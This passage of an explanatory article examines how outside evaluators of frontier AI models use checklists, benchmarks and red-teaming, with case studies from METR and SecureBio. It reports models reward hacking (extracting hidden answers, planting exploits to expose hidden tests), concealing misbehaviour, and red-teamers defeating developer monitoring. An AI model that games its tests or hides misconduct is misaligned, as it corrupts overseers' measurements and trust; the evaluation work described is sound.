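# How third-party evaluations of frontier AI models balance checklists, benchmarks and expert red-teaming

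## What third-party evaluators do and where their judgement enters

Third-party evaluation of frontier AI models is testing by organisations that did not build the models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer, the company that trains it and decides on its release, also tests it and publishes the results in a "system card" alongside the release. Outside evaluators provide a second opinion. They have less financial stake in the result and sometimes have expertise the developer lacks, such as in virology. Some run tests on the model, while others assess the developer's evidence. Evaluators, developers and policy researchers disagree about how much of this work should follow a procedure written in advance and how much should be left to the evaluator's judgement.

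### The evaluators and the claims they test

The field is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do on their own and studies whether developers could lose control of them. It is funded mostly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but accepts free use of their models. Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests models' abilities in biology. Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking ability, including that of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing*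 (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits both with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

Third-party evaluators test four kinds of claim. Capability claims concern what a model can do when someone tries to draw out its full ability, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in real software. Safeguard claims concern whether the refusals, filters and monitors around the model withstand attempts to get past them. Behaviour claims concern what the model does without being asked, such as lying or going beyond its task. Claims about the developer's own practices include whether the company would notice if an agent it runs internally misbehaved.

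At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that third-party evaluation focused on capability and, increasingly, behaviour, with little work on company practices. METR, at least, has since moved towards company practices. Its *Updates* for 2026 list two pre-release model evaluations, four reviews of Anthropic's written risk assessments, and two attempts to defeat the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

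### Three activities and three instruments

People use terms such as "audit" and "evaluation" loosely. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, spoke to developers and assessors for a report on AI testing. He recalled in a podcast, *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (Frazier, Jones and Patja, 2024), that some of them treated audits as one type of evaluation and others treated evaluation as one part of an audit. This does practical harm. Bogen points out in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025) that a legislature can require "red-teaming" without saying what it should accomplish, and get an exercise that meets the requirement in name only.

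An evaluation is a test or measurement of a model, its safeguards or its behaviour. Verification is narrower and confirms whether a specific statement is true, such as a company's claim about how much computing power it used in training. An audit uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, and ends in a reported conclusion. One audit may contain many evaluations and verifications. Most of what third parties do today is evaluation. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing in their full sense does not yet exist. However, they count a 2025 METR review of Anthropic's evidence among the first to reach the lowest of their four assurance levels (stated degrees of confidence).

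Evaluators mainly use checklists, benchmarks and expert red-teaming. A checklist sets out in advance the steps to take, conditions to meet or facts to report. For GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI the questions on an "assurance checklist", and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its own measurements were not misleading. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, run in the same way on different models. In Jones's example, a school history exam, the tester asks the model several hundred questions and marks its answers against the answer sheet, which gives a score that can be compared across models.

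In red-teaming, skilled people search for failures, choosing their approach and changing it as they learn. In March 2026 METR published the results of one such search, in which a staff member spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. Bogen notes that some people use the term only for this kind of broad probing, while others use it for investigating one specific line of attack. In both cases the tester decides what to try next, which isn't possible with a benchmark.

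### The decisions inside an evaluation

METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The evaluation is worth following from start to finish because the measurement went badly and METR still had to reach a conclusion.

An evaluation begins with a threat model, a statement of who could cause which harm, by what route and with what resources. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used one threat model in which AI automates AI research and development (R&D) and another, "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and runs outside anyone's control. A rule can set the list of harms that every evaluator must consider. Brundage and colleagues propose four categories: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security such as theft of the model, and social harms such as emotional dependence. But someone still has to judge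 which routes to a harm are realistic, and that judgement determines which tests to run. If the hard part of making a biological weapon is laboratory work, a quiz on published microbiology measures the wrong thing. Companies and evaluators typically don't publish substantive threat models, so outsiders can seldom check this first judgement.

The next decision is scope, which includes the version of the model, the risks to test and the number of days. METR chose to measure Sol's capabilities and largely leave aside alignment, the match between a model's aims and its developer's intentions, because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. Another evaluator could disagree. Time is easier to regulate. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of an evaluation, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business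 days. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five for a model called Astra, narrowed its assessment, and ended up with four. A rule can establish that this was too short, but an expert has to decide what to drop. Who sets the scope also matters, and the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) treats a developer's control over which systems and questions an inquiry covers as a measure of the inquiry's independence.

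Then the developer grants access. With black-box access, evaluators send the model inputs and see only its outputs. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internal workings, such as its written reasoning (its "chain of thought") or the raw numbers from which it picks each word. White-box access covers everything, including the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the architecture and the training data. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its software for agents, and written answers to a questionnaire, which amounts to grey-box access. A contract or standard can set a minimum level of access, but evaluators still have to judge whether that access is enough to support the claim being made and how far to trust the questionnaire answers.

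Elicitation is the effort to draw out the best performance or the worst behaviour a model can produce. It depends heavily on the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which the model carries out a task. Comparing models requires a rule that specifies the harness, the number of attempts and the computing budget, but such a rule can't determine when the evaluator has tried hard enough. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the tester prompted it badly, and it takes experience to tell which. Instructions can also affect a model's conduct as well as its performance. METR believes, for example, that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of its tasks influence how often a model cheats.

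Scoring can require judgement even when there is a rule for it. METR reports a "50% time horizon", which is roughly how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Under its standing rule, an attempt involving cheating counts as a failure. Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. Under the standing rule, its time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When METR counted the cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, well outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long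 tasks then had no data left.

The same runs gave results that differed by a factor of more than twenty, depending on one line in the scoring rule. Having the rule in advance stopped METR from picking the number it liked, but people still had to judge which attempts were cheating and whether the 11.3-hour figure was meaningful.

Answering that question requires interpretation, and METR answered that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. Based instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-run trend in AI capabilities, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

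Interpreting the model's conduct took even more judgement. METR had seen the model cheat, and OpenAI had passed on incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring because a company that detects and reports overt misconduct would probably catch something worse, whereas a future model with a much cleaner record might have learned to hide its misconduct. Under a checklist with a line for "conceals misbehaviour", the same facts would have counted as a plain failure. METR's inference is sensible, but it depends on how good OpenAI's monitoring is, and METR itself said that a pre-release test cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading detection. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss-of-control risks, published the results of a three-week stress test of that monitoring. According to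 METR, they found a number of new vulnerabilities, which somewhat weakens the reassurance given in June.

METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI had set that threshold beforehand, but METR had to judge whether the evidence met it, and relied less on the formal measurement than on background evidence. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions at their request, and warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

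### Generating facts and analysing evidence

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes two jobs that the Sol evaluation combines. The first is fact generation, which means producing new findings about a model or a safeguard. Shlegeris's examples are METR's and AISI's tests of dangerous capabilities, CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek, and Apollo's tests for scheming. The second is evidence analysis, in which the assessor takes facts that mostly come from the developer and judges what conclusions they support. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are of this type. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR used non-public material to help examine Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from its models automating R&D was very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, though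 the risk could still be low.

Reviewing a safety argument leaves more room for judgement than running a test. A second team with the same access can rerun a test, and should get a similar score if the tasks and scoring are fixed. A reviewer's assessment of an argument can't be checked this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists faults that reviewers look for in safety arguments, such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, but acknowledges that results vary with the reviewer's expertise. Reviewers can use a checklist to remember which faults to look for, but they still have to judge whether an argument contains them.

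Shlegeris doubts that one organisation should do both jobs, since the skills differ and outsiders will need to generate only a small part of the relevant facts. Shlegeris also complains that *Frontier AI Auditing* and similar papers conflate the two. The Sol evaluation suggests some reason to keep them close, though. METR knew how little weight its 11.3-hour figure deserved because its own people had reviewed the cheating. An analyst who received only the number and its interval would have found that harder to judge. By Shlegeris's classification, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also combines the two jobs.

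### What the dispute is about

Brundage and colleagues see the central difficulty as making standards for auditors neither too rigid nor too flexible. Overly rigid standards turn audits into box-ticking that misses actual risks, while overly flexible ones invite corner-cutting by auditors and "opinion shopping", in which a developer looks for an auditor who will give the favourable answer. Rigid standards are vulnerable, in their account, to Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, people work on the measure and neglect what it stood for. Standards bodies also take years to revise their texts, while AI capabilities change within months. Brundage and colleagues would therefore keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the practices vary.

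"Rigid" and "flexible" cover three independent questions here. The first is who chooses the methods. When an outsider replicates a developer's test with identical prompts and scoring, the developer has chosen them. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls open-ended assessment, the assessor chooses. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their methods and to widen the scope in response to what they find.

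Brundage and colleagues want audits to start from existing criteria for what result would count as safe enough, but they acknowledge that no accepted set is detailed enough yet. Without one, evaluators can fall back on the developer's own policy, as METR did with Sol.

Another question is whether the evaluator must report the scope, exclusions, access, degree of confidence and reasoning in a set form, whatever the result. New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows that rules can be strict on one of these questions and loose on another. It prescribes the bias measure that an independent auditor must calculate and makes employers publish a summary, but sets no score that a tool must reach. Bogen finds it excellent for comparing organisations but poor at finding new forms of discrimination. A red-teaming exercise could instead give evaluators complete freedom of method but require a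 strict form for the report.

The two sides are less opposed than they sound. The complaint about box-ticking is mostly about fixed methods, while opinion shopping is easiest where the pass mark and the report are negotiable, so one can consistently want free methods and strict reporting. But a report form records hours and access, not how hard or how cleverly somebody looked. A lenient red-teamer and a diligent one who both find nothing may file much the same report. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would at least show how much a verdict depends on who gives it.

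## Checklists and written procedures

Checklists in AI evaluation cover three things. Some set the conditions of the work, such as how many days the evaluator gets and who controls the final text. The developer must grant these. Some set out a method, from choosing a test to reading the logs, which an evaluator can follow without anyone's permission. Others list the facts that readers should learn afterwards. Whoever publishes the results decides whether to include them, and for most system cards that is the developer.

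### Conditions of work: the AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluation organisations, so evaluators largely wrote it for themselves. METR staff contributed, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). SecureBio, which co-developed AEF-1, has published an account of how it meets each part. The document is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators fill in and publish with their results.

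SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will get, and for versions without safety filters or safety training. It wants the latter to find out what the model could do if somebody gets around the safeguards after release. SecureBio reports which versions it received, and if it thinks the access was too limited to support a judgement, it says so in the public report.

The evaluator chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the text. The developer sees the report before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but it can't remove a result for being unflattering. If SecureBio withholds anything, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. METR, another early adopter, put a statement of this kind at the top of its Frontier Risk Report, along with the exact dates of the assessment.

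The conflict-of-interest rules bar the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and require the evaluator to disclose other potential conflicts. Some companies pay SecureBio to cover its costs, but the terms of payment never depend on the results.

Critics have targeted this part of AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) searches the checklist for answers that would be both truthful and misleading. One item covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation, but not someone who left the developer last month or is discussing a job there. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and METR correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests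 from the previous 48 months as relevant.

The METR example is less damning because Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure section, where METR apparently disclosed more than the employment item required. In a more awkward example, Bak-Coleman says that the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, credits a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, so an evaluator could have listed the job there. But that requirement lets the evaluator decide what is relevant, and the specific questions were supposed to reduce that discretion.

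A look-back period would be an easy way to close this gap. Barring people with past ties to the companies would do more harm, because it would shrink the pool of qualified evaluators. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. In a field of a few dozen organisations, a standard probably can't require much more than disclosure for now.

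### SecureBio's four days with Astra

SecureBio's disclosure on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how a checklist can expose poor evaluation conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* is dated 3 September 2026. NPR reported that SecureBio listed the five business days agreed for the evaluation, the four it received (six calendar days), and the 20 or more that are often necessary under AEF-1.

The disclosure gave outsiders several facts that a system card could easily have left out. SecureBio had a fifth of the time that evaluators say is often necessary. Most of that shortfall was in the agreement SecureBio had accepted, and it lost one more day afterwards. The scope was also narrower than SecureBio would have chosen. Readers can now give the biology results less weight, especially any finding that something was absent.

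None of this gave SecureBio more time. OpenAI controlled the model and the release date, and AEF-1 is voluntary. Under its wording, 20 days are only "often" necessary, so a company can always answer that its case was an exception. Nobody can learn from the form what the dropped tests would have found. Four days was short even by the field's standards. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said this happens because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

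SecureBio's next big assignment from OpenAI went better. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. That is 15 weekdays from first access to final report. Nothing SecureBio has published shows that the earlier disclosure was the reason for the improvement, and OpenAI may have had a looser schedule.

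The dates show that the additional time made it possible to test a fix. SecureBio tested whether the model would help someone evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, earlier models had refused every such request, while the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%. (Versions with the full production safeguards refused all of them throughout.) After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request with the filters off. Preliminary findings were ready on the fifth weekday, so a one-week evaluation might well have caught the problem, but it would have left almost no time to test the fix. A standard that only counts days doesn't guarantee that time, and requiring time to retest after a fix might be worth more than some of the 20 days.

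### Method: NIST AI 800-2 and the Network's guidance

Checklists of method set out how to run a test once the evaluator has the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers automated evaluations in NIST AI 800-2. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on it with *Best Practice*, guidance written specifically for third-party evaluators. The Network is a body of government institutes with ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Singapore. *Best Practice* covers evaluations in which software, often another language model, grades the answers.

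Before running any tests, the evaluator writes down the purpose of the evaluation and defines what it should and should not measure. The evaluator then surveys existing benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator records what it is supposed to measure, inspects some of the questions by hand where possible, and considers whether it is so easy that the best models score about the same and whether its answers may have leaked into training data.

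The evaluator then designs the protocol, which fixes the questions, prompts, settings and scoring. The Network takes three principles for this from NIST AI 800-2: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. These principles are in tension. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but identical prompts may be unfair to a model that responds badly to them. The Network therefore lets the degree of standardisation depend on the purpose of the evaluation, so evaluators following the procedure still have to use judgement.

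The most exact instructions cover elicitation, in which an evaluator tries many prompts and settings and keeps the ones that work, to see a model's full ability. The Network advises splitting the questions into three sets that don't overlap: two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score, which nobody looks at until tuning is over. It calls failing to separate tuning data from final data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

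Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions and reports the best score, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. Each measured score will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will on average be nearly 1.9 standard deviations too high, at about 63%, which is 13 points above the true rate. The same prompt would average about 50% on new questions. In practice the errors are correlated because the prompts share the same questions, so the inflation would be smaller, but the best score would still be too high on average.

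The remaining steps are mostly routine. Evaluators should start with small runs to catch bugs, keep full logs, record the exact model version and settings, and compare the automated grader's marks with human marks on a sample. They should also read transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, because an average score may not show that a model misread the instructions or found the answers online. If a model's output mentions that it is being tested, they should report that.

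A new organisation that followed all this would avoid many basic errors, but the Network's guidance covers only the part of the work that is easiest to write down. It excludes red-teaming, tests of what a model tends to do unprompted, expert assessment of specialised tasks, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and the interpretation of results. Most of the difficulty in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol lay in interpreting results and in long agentic tasks, and the Network mostly refers readers elsewhere for the latter. The Network also acknowledges that it doesn't know which steps an evaluator short of money should do first, which is close to the main practical question for small nonprofits with a week's access.

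### Reporting: audit cards and STREAM

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard list of what an evaluation report should contain. They drew it from 25 earlier works and refined it in interviews with ten experts. An audit card covers six subjects: who the evaluators are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and what review their work received. For each subject, the evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

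Staufer and colleagues compared existing practice with this standard by hand-scoring 20 reports on frontier systems, published by developers and third parties between 2023 and early 2025. They gave each report a score on each of the nine elements, with 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The overall average was 0.86. Scores were fairly high for what was evaluated (1.25) and how (1.15), but low for access and resources (0.35). They were lowest for the integrity of the process (0.15), which covers how the evaluators were chosen, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they had. Only three reports contained any information on integrity, and even these mostly described the contracts of people recruited to provide human comparison scores. No report described what change to the model would make its findings out of date.

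The sample is small and hand-picked, and a three-point scale is crude, so differences of a few tenths between reports don't mean much. The gap between 1.25 and 0.15 is harder to attribute to these limitations. Evaluators and developers described the technical work but left out most of what readers need to judge its independence. The survey also predates AEF-1, whose adopters now disclose much of the missing information.

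These scores measure only how fully a report describes the work, so using them to rank evaluations is risky. As Staufer and colleagues explain, a report that openly says nobody reviewed the work, and justifies this, earns full marks for review. The highest average score in the sample, 1.44, went to a developer's own report, Google's paper on Gemini 1.5. Two reports by government institutes got 1.25, and METR's three got between 0.78 and 0.89.

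*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is narrower and more detailed. It is a standard for reporting benchmark results on chemical and biological weapons risk, written with advice from 23 experts. It includes a three-page template for developers, and outsiders can use the standard to grade a published report. Its items follow the evaluation from threat model to conclusion. Reports should give the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and how human experts performed on the same test. More demanding items cover which results would have ruled a dangerous capability in or out, and any notable disagreements over what the results meant.

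Small omissions can make a score unusable. McCaslin and colleagues point out that for its report on the o3 model, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a laboratory-protocol benchmark, from multiple choice to open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who doesn't know the details can't compare the new score with an old one.

A later comparison, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), applied STREAM to published reports. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but 8 of 22 for another test in the same document. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. Developers also reported differently on the same benchmark. The number of criteria met for at least one test in a report was far higher than the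 number reports generally met for any single test. This suggests that part of the problem was inconsistency, which a template should help to reduce.

### The case for checklists

These surveys support the case for checklists. Before someone wrote down what a report should contain, few readers would have noticed a missing statement about funding or access. With a list, anyone can count the omissions. Similarly, SecureBio's four days look alarming only when compared with the 20 in the standard.

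Lists also make evaluations easier to compare. Two scores on the same benchmark may differ because the models differ or because the testers used different harnesses, and a reader can tell which only if both reports give the settings. UK AISI expects the Network's guidance to make evaluations more comparable, and the Canadian government gives comparability as one aim of the disclosure principles in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*.

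Written procedures probably help new evaluators most. An experienced evaluator already knows to keep the questions used for tuning out of the final test, but a new one may learn this only after publishing an inflated score. If legislatures start to require outside evaluation, many more organisations will have to do it, and written procedures are the quickest way to bring them up to a basic standard.

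Shared terms may also give evaluators more bargaining power, though this argument is more speculative. An evaluator who asks for 20 days and full editorial control can look difficult, especially when a rival would accept less. If every reputable evaluator asks for the same terms, the developer has to explain a refusal. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators who work inside AI companies to have the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, protection from retaliation, and no other significant business with the company. It also calls for conditions like these to be standardised, codified and enforced.

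There is little evidence so far that this will work. In the same month as the letter, Anthropic announced the first embedded evaluation partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture. NPR reported that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, which looks like the kind of tie the signatories wanted to exclude. The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), recommends third-party assessment "where appropriate", which gives evaluators very little to hold a company to. Standard terms make a refusal more visible, but a company can still refuse if it doesn't mind being seen to do so.

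### Taking a step and taking it well

The main weakness of checklists is that they can confirm that evaluators took a step without showing that they did it well. For example, one STREAM item requires a report to describe its elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail". Two teams might test the same model for knowledge useful in making a biological weapon. One might use a single plain prompt, the default settings, no tools and one attempt per question. The other might spend two weeks trying prompts, give the model a search tool and raise its reasoning effort until the scores stop improving. Both would satisfy the item by describing exactly what they did, and the first team would find this easier because it has less to describe.

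If the first team reports a low score, the model may look safer than it is. A developer that wants to release the model has no reason to complain, and a rushed evaluator can point to a completed form. Scoring the report against STREAM would not catch this problem, since McCaslin and colleagues say their standard addresses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation itself. Filling in the form also takes time, which Staufer and colleagues list among the drawbacks of audit cards. If an evaluator has four days, an afternoon spent on paperwork leaves less time for testing.

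Defenders of checklists can reply that disclosure is meant to let other people judge quality, not to certify it. In the example, an experienced evaluator who reads "one attempt, default settings, no tools" will see that the low score means little, and might never have found out without the checklist item. Over time, evaluators who publish poor work should also lose their reputations for it.

I find no fault with this reply where the readers are other evaluators.

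It is weaker for everyone else. The experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers are short of time and technical background and tend to read evaluation reports at a high level. An official deciding whether to worry about a model may therefore see the score and miss the two sentences that undermine it. Late publication is another limit. SecureBio published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on 2 December, 15 days after the model's release, when readers could no longer influence the decision to release it.

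Security concerns also limit what a report can disclose, because a full account of how a team got dangerous biological answers out of a model could help someone else do the same. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give such details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. This is sensible, but the public then has to trust the third party's judgement. Even with a detailed report, outsiders may be unable to repeat the test if the model version or the questions are private.

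Disclosure is most useful when readers have something to compare it with. A layperson can compare four days with the figure of 20 in AEF-1, but nobody has an equivalent figure for elicitation effort. The closest thing is a check that the Network recommends for a different purpose, detecting a badly configured copy of a model. Evaluators compare early results with the scores the developer has published and investigate any large gap. The first team in the example would probably fail that check if the developer had published a score on the same test and had tried hard to get a high one.

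## Benchmark suites and what their scores can establish

An evaluator's early result and the developer's published score are often produced in different ways, so comparing them directly can mislead. A benchmark score depends on the model, the tasks, the harness, the computing budget, the number of runs, and the rule for marking and averaging the results. People choose these test conditions mostly before the test, but sometimes after seeing how it went.

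### From a task to a score

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests models on a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has instructions, a computer environment, and success criteria that a program can check. The testing software, or harness, gives the model the instructions, then runs the model's commands and returns the output until the model submits its work or uses up its allowance of time and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

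METR staff first try the model on a small development set, where they choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the larger test set, with six independent runs per task, or about 1,000 runs in all. This takes at least one to two weeks, rather than the day it would take in theory, because the software breaks, some tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious runs.

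The tester then has to combine the graded attempts into one score. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success on every attempt, and the tester gives it three independent attempts at each task. Its average score will be about 60%. If the tester counts only tasks that the model solves all three times, the score will be about 22% (0.6³), and if one success is enough, about 94% (1 − 0.4³). The right choice depends on the threat model. Requiring success every time makes sense for an agent that pays a company's bills, while counting a single success makes sense when the concern is an attacker who can keep trying.

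ShellBench tests models on everyday chores involving emails, calendars and receipts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*, GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. About 10% of the attempts that produced the right result also broke a safety requirement, so scores depend on whether those attempts count as successes.

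### How far chance can move a score

If a model's success rate on n independent tasks is p, the standard error of that rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate the model would achieve on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For 60 successes in 100 tasks, it is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, so the result is 60% plus or minus roughly 10 points. Because n is under a square root, halving that margin takes 400 tasks.

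Suppose one model scores 60% on 100 tasks and a second scores 70% on a different 100. The margin on the difference between them is about 13 points, so the 10-point lead could be luck. Giving both models the same tasks can reduce that margin a lot. If the second model solves everything the first solved plus ten more tasks, the margin shrinks to about 6 points, and the lead is clear. But if the second model solves 25 tasks that the first failed and fails 15 that the first solved, the margin is still about 12 points. Readers can calculate the margin for shared tasks only if the evaluator publishes each model's result on each task.

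Running each task more times reduces the uncertainty in a benchmark score only modestly, because most of it comes from which tasks happen to be in the set. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the model has an even chance on each mixed task, going from one run per task to six on a 100-task set with this split reduces the standard error only from 5 percentage points to about 4.2. Treating the 600 runs as 600 separate tasks would give 2 points, which understates the uncertainty by about half.

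The standard error formula also fails when the measured success rate is near 0% or 100%, which matters for safety. If a model never succeeds at a dangerous task in 100 attempts, the calculated standard error is zero, but the true success rate may not be. A model that succeeds 3% of the time would still fail all 100 independent attempts in about one of every 20 such tests. To rule out a 1% success rate with the same confidence, the evaluator needs about 300 attempts without a success.

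### METR's time horizon

A score of 60% on one benchmark can't be compared with 60% on a harder one. METR's time horizon gets around this by ranking tasks according to how long they take a human expert. For most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to do the work, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve for each model that gives the chance of success on a task of human length t:

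p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from 10 hours to 20. For example, if h is four hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task.

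METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. METR also warns that its human testers have little background on each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

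This scale lets METR put weak and strong models on one graph. In its January update of the suite, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 3.6 minutes for one version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. From 2023 onwards, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 131 days.

The estimates are much less reliable for the most capable models. To estimate h, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and the newest models fail very few. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR now labels any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. METR also has too few people to time. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that would take a person eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.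 In a later analysis of its assumptions, METR (2026) found that errors in task lengths probably inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models. One correction reduced these horizons by around 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

Scores also depend on which tasks are in the suite. In January METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimate for that version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress since 2023 looked faster, with a doubling time of 131 days compared with 165 on the old suite. METR attributes this to the new tasks probably having a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of having no rigid rule for selecting them. A confidence interval doesn't cover error from the choice of task population, because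 it only describes the uncertainty in drawing tasks from a given population.

### Deciding what counts as a success

Automated scoring still needs human judgement because of reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), human reviewers then found that some of the successes the scoring programs had marked as correct came from reward hacking, and discounting them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

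METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and staff look for others by hand. Several reviewers then decide whether each case counts as cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. But an unusual solution can be a clever answer or an exploit, depending on what the task's author intended and how clearly the instructions expressed it. Two careful teams could disagree about enough of the long tasks to change the estimate by hours.

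Even when everyone agrees that a model cheated on a run, it is unclear what the run shows about the model's ability. Counting it as a failure assumes the model can't do the task honestly, which nobody has tested, while counting it as a success treats the shortcut as proof of ability. Dropping the run raises the estimate of the model's ability if models cheat mostly on tasks they can't otherwise do, because it removes likely failures. METR's rule of counting cheats as failures is a reasonable default for comparing models. For a safety decision, it is more honest to publish the result under more than one rule, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

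### One harness for all, or the best for each

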